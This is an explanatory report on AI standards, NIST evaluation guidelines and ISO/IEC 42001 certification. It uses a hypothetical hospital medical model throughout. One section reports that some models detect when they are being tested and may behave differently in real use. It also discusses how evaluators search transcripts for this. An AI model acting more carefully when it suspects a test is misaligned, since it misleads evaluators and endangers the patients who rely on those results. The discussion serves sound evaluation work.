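An industry specification has no fixed timetable because its owner decides when it is ready. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to other software, in November 2024. It issued three revisions within about a year, time that a standards committee might have spent on its working draft.

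A consortium may hold votes and take public comment, and some consortia come close to meeting the Circular's definition. Others restrict membership or charge heavily for a vote. Either way, a specification's owner can usually change the rules as well as the text. A hospital that writes an industry specification into a contract should name the version. Otherwise the developer could be tested against requirements that did not exist when it signed.

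### Zero drafts

NIST is trying to shorten the committee process by doing some of the work beforehand. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", thorough first drafts that a standards body can take over. NIST says AI standards are needed quickly but also require many kinds of expertise that standards committees usually lack, and that it is hard to meet both needs at once.

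NIST first proposes topics and asks which matter most. For each topic it selects, it publishes an outline for comment, writes a full draft, and revises the draft after more comments. People can respond by email or at listening sessions, so they can contribute without joining a committee. NIST then submits the revised draft to a standards body as a proposal.

NIST chose two of four candidate topics, the documentation of AI models and datasets, and TEVV (testing for short). Work on documentation is much further along. NIST published its *Extended Outline* (2025) in September of that year and a full draft in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) identifies the draft as the first document the pilot has released. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST still has to publish a final version before it can hand the text over.

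There was only an outline for testing when NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, and no full draft appears to have followed. Testing is the more important of the two for outside evaluators.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing a model or dataset to the public and advice on keeping the descriptions accurate and up to date. The draft also explains why a voluntary document uses the word "shall". Nobody has to adopt the document, but a developer who claims to conform to it must meet every requirement marked "shall". "Should" marks a recommendation, which a developer can ignore and still conform.

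The draft defines a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters (the numbers learned in training). Suppose the medical product has a separate filter that blocks any reply recommending a drug dose. The filter may do more for patients' safety than anything inside the model, but a document could conform to the draft without mentioning it. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the centre's objection that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact. The centre also pointed to several existing research frameworks for documenting whole systems.

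Amironesei and Dunietz anticipate this objection, saying that documentation of whole systems is less mature and that NIST has found no principled way to decide which surrounding components to include. This is a fair reason to postpone a standard for systems, but it leaves buyers with a description of something other than the product on sale. The centre's more modest request, that NIST commit to covering systems later, seems hard to refuse.

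The proposed standard on testing would be more abstract. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a general framework for designing an evaluation, and puts the methods in an appendix because they are changing too fast to standardise. It treats testing as one strictly specified form of evaluation. For example, scoring the medical model's replies to a fixed set of messages would count as testing, while interviewing the physicians who use it would count as evaluation but not as testing.

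The outline also acknowledges that evaluators of AI systems will often have to report probabilities, and that a result may stop being true when the system or its surroundings change. The framework would not specify how many messages evaluators should use.

Both texts are supposed to go to INCITS/AI, which would have to propose them to SC 42, and SC 42 would then have to accept them. NIST expects to contribute heavily after that, though only as what Amironesei and Dunietz call "one voice among many". The other countries could rewrite the texts or decline the project. Still, a well-prepared first draft is one of the better ways to influence a committee, and in a March 2026 briefing NIST linked the pilot to the AI Action Plan's aim of promoting American approaches in international bodies.

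It is too early to say whether the pilot saves time. If NIST handed over the documentation draft in March 2027 and SC 42 voted on the proposal at once, the default path would end around June 2030, more than five years after NIST announced the project. The shortest path would end around March 2028. Most of the possible time saving therefore depends on whether SC 42 will skip stages, which NIST can't decide.

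### The NIST AI Consortium

The NIST AI Consortium is now responsible for part of the work on testing. NIST set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it, widened its aims to include innovation and the adoption of American AI, and invited new members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of a continuing shift in approach under President Trump.

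The consortium has six task groups:

- One works on the zero draft for testing.
- One develops a way of annotating AI's risks and effects for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing them.
- One looks for gaps in the science of evaluation.
- One works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on problems such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information.
- One writes templates for documentation.
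- One, revived from the old consortium, deals with chemical and biological security.

The documentation group's remit includes whole AI systems and the tests performed on them, so it could eventually fill the gap that the Center for Democracy and Technology identified.

The consortium is a research partnership and would not qualify as a consensus body under the Circular. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations may join, after screening, and they normally have to sign a cooperative research agreement, which must name everyone who contributes, even informally. NIST selects qualified applicants in the order they apply, which does not balance developers against consumer groups. NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

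The agreement also restricts members to a short approved statement about the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements, but NIST asks them to submit opinion articles and other outside pieces for clearance. This could discourage a civil-society member from saying publicly that the testing group was conceding too much to developers, though a government agency may reasonably want to stop companies from using its name to advertise their products. The restriction matters less because the group can't adopt a standard, and its draft should still go out for public comment, when outsiders can criticise it freely.

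### Three hard cases

The AI Risk Management Framework is a technical guideline rather than a consensus standard, because NIST alone decided the final text and no balanced body voted on it. NIST did hold workshops, publish drafts and take comments from anyone, and it has called the process consensus-driven. The framework also does not fit the Circular's "government-unique" category well, since NIST wrote it for private companies as much as for agencies. It could still become a consensus standard if a standards body adopted it, because the definition includes texts that such bodies adopt as well as those they develop.

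A safety practice that several developers agree on is an industry specification. Suppose five AI companies decide to test every new model for hacking ability and publish a common method. They may be unanimous, but all five have the same interest in how hard the test is. The practice could meet the requirement of balance only if evaluators and customers had a real part in the decisions.

The distinction can have legal consequences, because an agreement among competitors may violate antitrust law. A 2004 statute, which uses the same five attributes, protects standards bodies from "per se" liability, under which courts treat certain agreements as illegal without examining their effects on competition. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit by NSS Labs, which tested security software, against AMTSO, an industry group that sets standards for such tests. AMTSO, whose principal members included the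 software maker Symantec, claimed the statute's protection. The Justice Department told the court in June 2019 that it should not dismiss the per se claims on that ground, because whether AMTSO qualified as a standards body was a question of fact. AI developers who write rules for their own evaluators would be in a similar position, and giving some of the evaluators a vote might strengthen their claim to the statute's protection.

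Finally, suppose an auditing firm writes its own criteria for AI companies, audits against them and sells a certificate to those that pass. The criteria are an industry specification, even if half the market uses them. An audit that followed only those criteria would not count as external assurance under the VET AI Act, even if the firm were wholly independent of the companies it audits and its criteria were stricter than anything a committee would accept. A federal agency could use the criteria if no consensus standard met its needs, and wide use in the market would count in their favour. The firm could offer its text to an accredited body, but it would then lose control of the contents.

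### Whether standards can keep up

The most obvious objection to consensus standards is that AI changes faster than committees can revise them. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a static standard for auditing AI is unlikely to be sufficient a year after publication. They cite ChatGPT, which gained new underlying models and the ability to handle images within a year. They also argue that writing more such standards does harm, because it adds to a pile of inconsistent and outdated standards that people ignore.

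They are largely right about test methods, because a list of questions that challenges one generation of models may be trivial for the next, and three years is several generations. Their argument is weaker for the parts of a standard that do not depend on the model. A definition of a dangerous medical error, or a rule that the people who grade the replies must not work for the developer, could last a decade.

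NIST's outline on testing follows this logic by leaving out the details of methods, but this is a serious weakness. An auditor can fail a company much more easily for exceeding a stated error rate than for choosing its objectives badly, and a developer could probably satisfy a general framework with tests that it already knew its model would pass. A durable framework therefore needs a companion text on methods that can be revised every few months, and a guideline or industry specification is better suited to that.

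Manheim and colleagues instead propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to keep methods up to date, somewhat as the Financial Accounting Standards Board maintains American accounting rules. A standing board with its own staff could act faster than a committee of volunteers spread over dozens of countries. But someone would have to pay for it and choose its members, and a small board might be easier for the industry to capture than a large committee. The accounting board has authority because federal securities regulators recognise its standards, and no AI regulator exists to do the same for an AI board.

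There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Lane accepts that AI standards often arrive after the technology is already in use, and finds no shared method for measuring whether developing standards promotes innovation or trust. Supporters of faster standards and supporters of slower, more careful ones are therefore both guessing about the benefits.

### Who can afford a seat

Serving on a committee for three years takes a lot of staff time, even where membership is cheap. A large developer can assign several engineers to the work, but a patients' organisation with six employees probably can't spare anyone. OMB tells agencies choosing a standard to consider whether fees and other barriers kept out small firms, public interest groups or the general public. Manheim and colleagues write that people harmed by algorithms are rarely represented in current work on standards.

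ANSI's rules offer some protection against one interest dominating a committee. SERI, a nonprofit that sets standards for recycling electronics, quotes the traditional test: no interest category may make up more than a third of a committee on safety standards, or a majority of a committee on other subjects. Someone would have to decide whether an AI evaluation standard counted as a safety standard. On a twelve-member committee, developers could hold up to four seats if it did and six if it did not.

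The test has two weaknesses. First, ANSI (2025) treats these limits as historical criteria, and a committee that does not meet them must try to recruit the missing groups but may not succeed. Second, the protection depends on how the committee defines its categories. A committee of four AI developers, four companies that buy AI and four consulting firms would meet the one-third limit with no patient or consumer advocates. SC 42 has a different problem, since its votes belong to countries and a consumer group must first persuade its own national committee.

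Defenders of the process can reply that the alternatives give outsiders even less say. A company writing its own specification does not have to offer them seats, and NIST does not have to give them a vote. Federal agencies can also join committees, and OMB considers that their participation contributes to balance. Zero drafts make it easier to be heard at the start. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which favours "industry-led" standards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology could both comment without joining a committee.

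That is an improvement, but comments at this stage have the least lasting effect, because the committee can later undo any concession a consumer group wins in a zero draft, and the group may not be there to object. Paying for public-interest members to attend through the final ballot would do more for balance than another round of early comments. NIST's small AI budget would make it hard to pay for many of them.

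### Paying to read the text

NIST's guidelines are free, but ISO sells most of its standards. ISO/IEC 42001, on the management of AI, costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. A hospital group can easily afford that, though it may have to buy several others, because standards refer to one another for definitions and requirements. A patient who wants to know what a certificate on the hospital's website means is unlikely to buy the standard.

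Standards bodies reply that sales help to fund their work, and that making texts free would raise membership fees and make it even harder for small organisations to take part. This argument has some merit, but it is weaker when a government relies on the text. OMB tells agencies to consider how much a standard costs to read, and whether its owner will offer free read-only access while the public comments on a proposed rule. An agency may still choose a standard that is expensive or that the public cannot read for free during the comment period.

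NIST's zero draft of the documentation standard is free, and would presumably stay free if SC 42 adopted and changed it. A small clinic could then read the draft, but would have to buy the final standard to find out which of the draft's requirements SC 42 had kept.

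## What NIST's guidelines tell an evaluator to do

NIST published five documents on evaluating AI systems in 2026. AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 are final, while NIST may still change the others.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Draft of 30 January; comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmark results | Final, February |
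| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after deployment | Final, March |
| AI 200-2 | Building an assessment around one's own objectives | Draft of 7 August; comments closed on 6 October |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how far AI raises what people can do | Draft of 24 November; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

Of NIST's guidelines, AI 800-2 is the closest to a set of instructions. It covers tests in which software asks a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices in AI 800-2 as preliminary. It says such tests cannot meet every objective but are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2.

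Two later documents help show what the draft means in practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's numbered practices in order. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and adds detail for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, so its guide is not NIST's own text.

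### Stating the objective and choosing a test

If the hospital group hires an independent laboratory to test the medical model, the laboratory begins under AI 800-2 by defining its objective. "Is it safe?" is too vague to score. The international guide advises evaluators to name what they want to measure and define it precisely. The laboratory might define a dangerous error as advice that could delay urgent treatment or injure a patient who followed it.

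It should also list what it leaves out, such as messages with photographs, and measure each skill separately. If the model does badly on messages in Spanish, the hospital will want to know whether the model misread the Spanish or gave bad medical advice in fluent Spanish, because the developer would fix those two faults differently.

The objective also determines which statistic to report. An average may be enough to choose between two products. According to Princeton University, the draft lists measuring the best or worst case as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments. The hospital should probably care more about the worst reply to a message about chest pain than about the average reply to a request for a repeat prescription.

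Next, the laboratory selects a benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests surveying public benchmarks and reading some of their questions. For a medical model, many would be exam questions. An exam score does not directly measure the quality of a draft reply, so the laboratory would need evidence that the two are related. It should also check whether the benchmark is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too high to be distinguished. Contamination is another risk, because a model trained on the questions may do better on them than on new ones.

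Old messages from the hospital's own patients would avoid most of these problems, because nobody has published them and they resemble the ones the model will receive. But the international guide does not cover building a benchmark, which is the harder job. Someone has to remove the patients' names, decide how many messages should be urgent, and get physicians to agree on what a good reply contains. Let's say the laboratory does this for 1,000 messages.

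### Designing and running the test

According to Princeton, the draft has four principles for designing a test: comparability between models, external validity (whether the results hold in real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These often conflict. If the laboratory compares two products using identical instructions, it may handicap the one that works better with different wording. Under the international guide, evaluators score every model in the same way, but choose how far to standardise the instructions based on the purpose of the test.

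Performance optimisation means adjusting instructions and settings until the model shows the level of ability that the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon wants to see the best it can do, because a determined attacker would keep trying. The hospital, however, will use the product as delivered, so a laboratory that spent three weeks refining the instructions would be testing a better product than the one on sale.

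Tuning also makes it easy to fool oneself. If the laboratory tries forty settings and reports the best score, some of that score is luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- 2 to 5 questions for early experiments
- 70–80% for tuning
- 20–30% for the final test, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning.

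With 1,000 messages, that could mean 5 for experiments, 745 for tuning and 250 for the final test. The guide calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute numbers usually matter more. The laboratory has little reason to tune a finished product, so it could sensibly reserve far more than 250 messages for the final test.

The laboratory then records the settings, including the exact version of the model, the company serving it, how much "reasoning" it may do before answering, whether its safeguards are on, and its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Even at a temperature of zero, the same message can produce different drafts, so the guide recommends running each question several times.

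Five runs of 250 messages produce 1,250 drafts, too many for busy physicians to grade. Evaluators often use another language model as the judge, and the guide tells them to check its grades against human grades on a representative sample. That advice is sound but may not be enough when errors are rare. If 1.6% of the drafts are dangerous, a representative sample of 100 will contain one or two on average, too few to show how many the judge misses. The laboratory would do better to add drafts with known dangerous errors to the sample and count how many the judge catches.

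Before the full run, the laboratory should do small trial runs to find faults. Companies sometimes serve a model in a degraded form, for example with its numbers rounded to save computing power, which may lower its score. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal this. High scores need checking too, since models may look up answers online or find solution files left in the test environment. The guide recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it, keeping complete logs, and reading the transcripts, especially of failures and odd results.

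The last part of AI 800-2 covers analysis and reporting. It encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks for qualified claims. For example, the insurer could use the statement "In October, version 3.1 made a dangerous error in 2% of 1,250 drafts written in reply to 250 messages from this hospital, as graded by a model that we checked against two physicians." It is much clumsier than "The model is 98% safe," which lacks the necessary qualifications. Patients' privacy would probably prevent the laboratory from releasing the transcripts.

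### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Even a well-qualified percentage can refer to two different kinds of accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the questions in the test) from *generalized accuracy* (performance across the wider population of similar questions). The best estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty is different.

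Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the laboratory runs each one five times. The model solves 50 of them every time and each of the other 50 60% of the time, so its average is 80%.

For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from random variation in the model's answers to each question. A question the model solves 60% of the time has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per run, or 0.048 when averaged over five runs. Questions it always solves have zero variance. The variance of the overall average is therefore 50 × 0.048 / 100² = 0.00024. The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.55 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.0 points.

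The margin for generalized accuracy also accounts for chance in which questions are on the test. The model's true success rates, 100% and 60%, are each 20 points from the average, so the variance between questions is 0.2² = 0.04. Chance in individual answers adds 0.024 on average, for a total of 0.064. Dividing by 100 questions gives 0.00064, which makes the margin about 5.0 points.

The developer could thus claim "at least 76%" accuracy on this benchmark, where the range is 77% to 83%, but not on such questions in general, where the range is 75% to 85%. If an advertisement gave the figure without specifying which accuracy it referred to, the claim would be supported for only one of the two.

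More runs help much less with the second claim than with the first, as the same invented model shows.

| Questions and runs | Answers to grade | Margin on this benchmark | Margin for all such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 run each | 100 | 6.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 100 questions, 5 runs each | 500 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 questions, 50 runs each | 5,000 | 1.0 point | 4.0 points |
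| 400 questions, 5 runs each | 2,000 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |

The margin for the population will not fall below 3.9 points, however many times the laboratory repeats the same 100 questions. A buyer who wants to know about future patients should therefore pay for more messages before more runs.

Evaluators commonly calculate the margin of error from the spread of scores across questions. NIST finds that this works for generalized accuracy but makes the margin for benchmark accuracy too wide. It also finds that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions, so a developer whose model beats a rival's on a benchmark may still have little evidence that its model is better.

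AI 800-3 demonstrates another method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the odds of a correct answer depend on the gap between them. The analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. This often gives a narrower margin of error but requires more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. NIST tried the method on results from 22 models on three public benchmarks. On one of them, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. People choosing "hard" messages for the medical test could also misjudge which ones are hard for models.

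The 5-point margin is valid only if the 100 questions resemble a random sample from the population. If the laboratory took all its messages from one suburban clinic, the margin would not cover the hospital's other patients, and no statistical model could fix that afterwards. The draft of AI 800-2 similarly warns that an analysis may not account for changes in the wording of prompts or the conditions of the task.

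### What accuracy leaves out

Princeton University's comment mainly objects that benchmark evaluations concentrate on accuracy and neglect reliability. For example, two models could each score 80% on a 100-question benchmark, but one always solves the same 80 questions while the other's results vary between attempts. If each question is asked five times, the consistent model will get all five answers right on 80% of the questions, and the other on only 54%.

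The Princeton researchers prefer failures like the second model's, because someone can find the 20 bad questions and deal with them. If the medical model always fails on messages about insulin, the hospital can send those to a physician. If it fails on a different tenth of its messages every day, the hospital has to check all of them. They are usually right, but repetition can correct some random errors. Asking the first model each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 80% to about 84%, while the second would stay at 80%. That works for short answers, but there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among five letters to a patient.

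The comment divides reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: whether the system behaves the same way when someone repeats the task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with rewording, changes in the data and technical faults.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety: whether it stays within set limits, and how bad the results are when it does not.

The evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The systems often handled technical faults well but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The researchers call the findings preliminary and say they used few benchmarks. Newer models may do better. The findings concern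 agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds, so they apply less directly to a model that only drafts text.

The argument for measuring reliability doesn't depend on those results, because a hospital that sees only an average can't tell a model that makes fifty clumsy remarks from one that makes forty-nine and recommends a fatal dose. AI 800-3 already covers part of the problem, because its method separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models' answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the logic task.

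Princeton wants NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of a setting that evaluators trade off against cost. This would be expensive for a small laboratory, and running every question five times may reveal less than spending the same money on more questions. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a random subset of the questions and report how consistent the results are. NIST has not said publicly which changes it will accept and does not plan to publish the comments it received.

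### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would with real patients. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) reports that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently at other times. A larger sample would not help. If the medical model takes more care whenever it suspects a test, ten thousand test messages will give a very precise estimate of its behavior in tests, but that estimate will overstate how careful it is with patients.

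The hospital's messages could easily reveal to the model that it is being tested. If the laboratory replaced each patient's name with asterisks, the model might infer that nobody was waiting for a reply. Invented names would look more natural, as would messages that kept their original spelling mistakes and arrived one at a time through the hospital's ordinary software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep test conditions as close to real use as is practical, partly for this reason.

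It also tells evaluators to search the transcripts for remarks suggesting that the model suspects it is being tested. Another language model can do this search if people check a sample of its work. The evaluator should report any such remarks with the results and discuss how they might affect validity. Suppose 50 of the medical model's 250 transcripts contain such remarks. The laboratory could compare the error rate in those 50 with the rate in the other 200, but the comparison would be rough because the messages that looked like tests may also have been easier or harder.

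The guide notes that this approach's main weakness is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Measuring unspoken recognition remains an open research problem. Finding no mention of a test in the transcripts is therefore weak evidence that the model was behaving normally, and an evaluator shouldn't present it as stronger.

The guidelines thus give evaluators a way to disclose the problem and perhaps reduce it, but no way to correct a score for it. The best independent check is probably to monitor the model in real use. If it makes dangerous errors in 1% of drafts in the laboratory but 3% in its first month at the hospital, something is wrong with the test, even if the cause turns out to be that the hospital's patients differ from those in the test.

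### Monitoring after deployment

AI 800-4 deals with that kind of checking, but it is a survey of problems and gives few instructions. NIST's AI centre held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring. For the medical model, each could lead to a question like these:

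- Functionality: are the drafts still as accurate as they were in the test?
- Operations: does the service slow down on Monday mornings, when most messages arrive?
- Human factors: do physicians still read the drafts before sending them?
- Security: can a patient's message trick the model into revealing someone else's record?
- Compliance: does the hospital's use of the model still meet privacy law?
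- Large-scale impacts: is care getting worse for Spanish speakers across the state?

A pre-release benchmark would miss most of these. The question about physicians may be the most important for safety, because if a tired physician approves every draft unread, the assistant is effectively autonomous. Human factors also made up a larger share of workshop comments than of published research, which suggests to the authors that researchers have neglected the subject.

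The last category covers harm to society, which the VET AI Act mentions but gives no guidance on. NIST asks whether a system promotes "human flourishing", a phrase that also appears in the AI Action Plan. No auditor could check that as written, so the hospital would need a narrower measure, such as the average delay before an urgent message in Spanish reaches a physician.

People at the workshops complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another asked what to do after finding an anomaly. Monitoring may also invade privacy, since the records most useful for finding bad medical advice are the patients' messages. An outside evaluator may not see the system in use at all, because the hospital, the developer and the company running the servers each hold part of the information.

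The survey is a useful checklist of what a monitoring plan could include. But two hospitals could follow it faithfully and collect entirely different data, so it gives an auditor no specific requirements to check either hospital against.

### Building an assessment of one's own

For organisations that cannot find a suitable test, the draft AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method of building an assessment, which NIST calls a "TEVV-Athlon". The method is meant for every kind of AI, from simple statistical models to agents.

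According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the first stage is to "articulate and organize" and the second is to "define and construct". An organisation states its objectives before it decides what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence will mean. The finished assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

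Suppose the hospital wants to save its physicians time without missing urgent messages. Its evaluation might have Blocks for time saved and urgent messages missed. The Events could be a benchmark run on old messages and a two-week trial with twelve physicians. The Tools might include a grading form and software that records how long each reply takes. The benchmark alone could not show whether the physicians saved time, because correcting a draft might take them longer than writing the reply themselves.

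Starting from objectives should reduce pointless testing. The article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk, and suggests that NIST is trying to avoid this. The same problem could still arise if a developer chooses easy objectives for itself and then carefully completes all four stages.

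Another drawback of tailoring is that if every hospital builds its own assessment, a small clinic cannot compare their results or easily borrow one. The framework would work best for a buyer, or a buyer's evaluator, who knows how the system will be used and does not benefit from a good score. NIST has not settled even the basic vocabulary, since it asked commenters how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

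### Measuring what people can do with AI

A benchmark also can't show whether people do better with a model than without it. Researchers call the difference "uplift". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft of SP 2400-801, whose title uses "SI" because of the September order on "super intelligence". The comment period is 90 days, longer than for the other drafts.

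An uplift study compares people who have the AI system with people who have only the usual resources, such as an internet search. Suppose a laboratory gives 200 novices a difficult but harmless chemistry exercise and randomly assigns half of them to use a model. If 45 of the 100 with the model succeed, and 30 of the 100 without it, the uplift is 15 points. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so the true uplift could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. If the exercise stood in for part of making a weapon, an uplift of 2 points would be a minor convenience to the maker, but 28 points would be a serious concern.

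Such studies cost far more than benchmarks because researchers must recruit, train and pay participants. A newer model may appear before the results have been analysed, and participants who are supposed to work without AI may find AI-written answers in an ordinary search. Still, directly comparing people who work with and without AI is the best way to find out how much a model helps novices in practice, because its results on chemistry exams can overstate or understate that help.

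The hospital could use the same design to measure a benefit, by randomly assigning physicians to write replies with or without the drafts and comparing their speed and errors. If physicians make fewer dangerous errors with the model, the dangerous errors it makes on its own in a benchmark would matter less.

### No pass marks

An evaluator who followed all five documents would have a clear objective, a suitable test, a realistic margin of error and a plan for monitoring. But the documents provide only methods of measurement, so someone else would have to set an acceptable score before the evaluator could tell whether the medical model was good enough.

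In its comment, Princeton University suggests filling this gap by using thresholds to inform decisions about deploying AI, much as aircraft systems have to meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. The university adds that 90% accuracy may be acceptable for a system that assists a person but unacceptable for one that works alone.

NIST has good reasons not to set such thresholds. The right threshold for a medical model depends on how carefully physicians check the drafts and what happens to patients who would otherwise wait three days for a reply. A single federal threshold would be too strict for some hospitals and too lax for others. But leaving it out also suits developers, who can test thoroughly, report everything and release the product whatever the result.

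The international guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can. Nor does it set priorities for evaluators with little money. Small evaluators will have to skip some steps, so their claim to have followed the guidelines may not show which ones they took. A buyer should ask for a list of the practices the evaluator followed and those it dropped.

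NIST could help with pass marks without choosing them, by explaining how much evidence a given mark requires. For example, a laboratory that tests 250 independent messages and finds no dangerous drafts can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate meets the criterion of no more than one in ten thousand, it would need about 30,000 messages without a dangerous draft. If a hospital writes that limit into its contract without specifying the confidence required, the developer may test 1,000 messages, find no dangerous drafts and declare that it has passed, when the true rate could still be thirty times the limit.

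## Certification and accreditation for AI

A hospital without time to study test reports may instead ask the developer of a medical model for a certificate. Certification is a third party's written statement that something meets stated requirements. The certifier may have examined how the developer manages its AI, the model itself, or the knowledge of one of the developer's employees, so the hospital should first find out which.

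Companies and people can both call themselves "certified" in connection with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, so the two kinds of certification are easy to confuse. A company's certification means that an auditor examined how it runs its AI work, while a person's means that they met a training firm's requirements, typically by passing an exam. TRECCERT, which certifies people, advertises itself as the first organisation with American accreditation to do so for ISO/IEC 42001. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit, according to its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*.

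None of these certificates can replace another. A company's careful procedures don't guarantee a good model, and skilled engineers who keep no records can still build a good one. An auditor with excellent credentials can do bad work if the employer allows two days for a job that needs ten. The hospital could receive one company certificate and three personal ones and still not know how often the model misses a heart attack.

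However, ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers issued in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), allows a product certifier to rely on a company's management certificate instead of repeating the same checks. The certifier could then use its time to test the model.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. It has seven clauses of requirements, which for the medical model's developer would mean roughly the following:

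- Context: decide which products and parts of the company the system covers.
- Leadership: adopt an AI policy and put named people in charge of it.
- Planning: assess the risks and set objectives.
- Support: provide the staff, training and records that the plan needs.
- Operation: carry out the plan, for instance by testing each new version.
- Performance evaluation: monitor the results and audit the system internally.
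- Improvement: correct what went wrong and try to prevent it from happening again.

An annex adds 38 specific safeguards, called controls, under nine objectives. The company writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. It must also assess the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains. A competent assessment of the medical model would cover patients who write in Spanish.

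The standard sets no maximum error rate for medical replies, or for anything else, because it has to suit banks and games studios as well. Canada's national accreditation body concluded from a pilot project that the standard is too general on its own for riskier uses, which need an additional scheme for their sector, with testable criteria and rules for sampling, as forestry and food safety already have (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). A scheme for medical chatbots might specify how many messages to test and in which languages.

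American companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework have already done some of the work that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and NIST publishes a table matching the two. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) counts 281 references to the standard in that table. Of these, 202 are to an annex of guidance, 79 to the main clauses and none to the controls that a company must declare. This is less serious than the title suggests, because the guidance follows the numbering of the controls. But the table uses the final draft of the standard, so a company should check its results against the published edition.

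### How a certification audit proceeds

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditors first read the documents and check the design of the management system, then examine whether it works in practice. A company that passes both stages receives a certificate valid for three years, subject to a smaller "surveillance" audit every year.

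NSAI, Ireland's standards authority and one of the certifiers, bases audit length on how many of the client's staff work on AI, then adjusts it for the organisation and its systems. NSAI makes the final decision independently of the audit.

At the medical developer, the auditors might pick three of last year's twelve releases and ask for each release's test report, the name of the person who approved it, and proof that someone followed up complaints. They could do this without sending the model any patient messages.

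A buyer also needs to read the certificate's scope. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 covered Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers of other AWS services could not have relied on it. The company passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers. Under the January 2025 final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. An auditor could tell the medical developer that its testing in Spanish looks insufficient, but could not recommend a specific fix.

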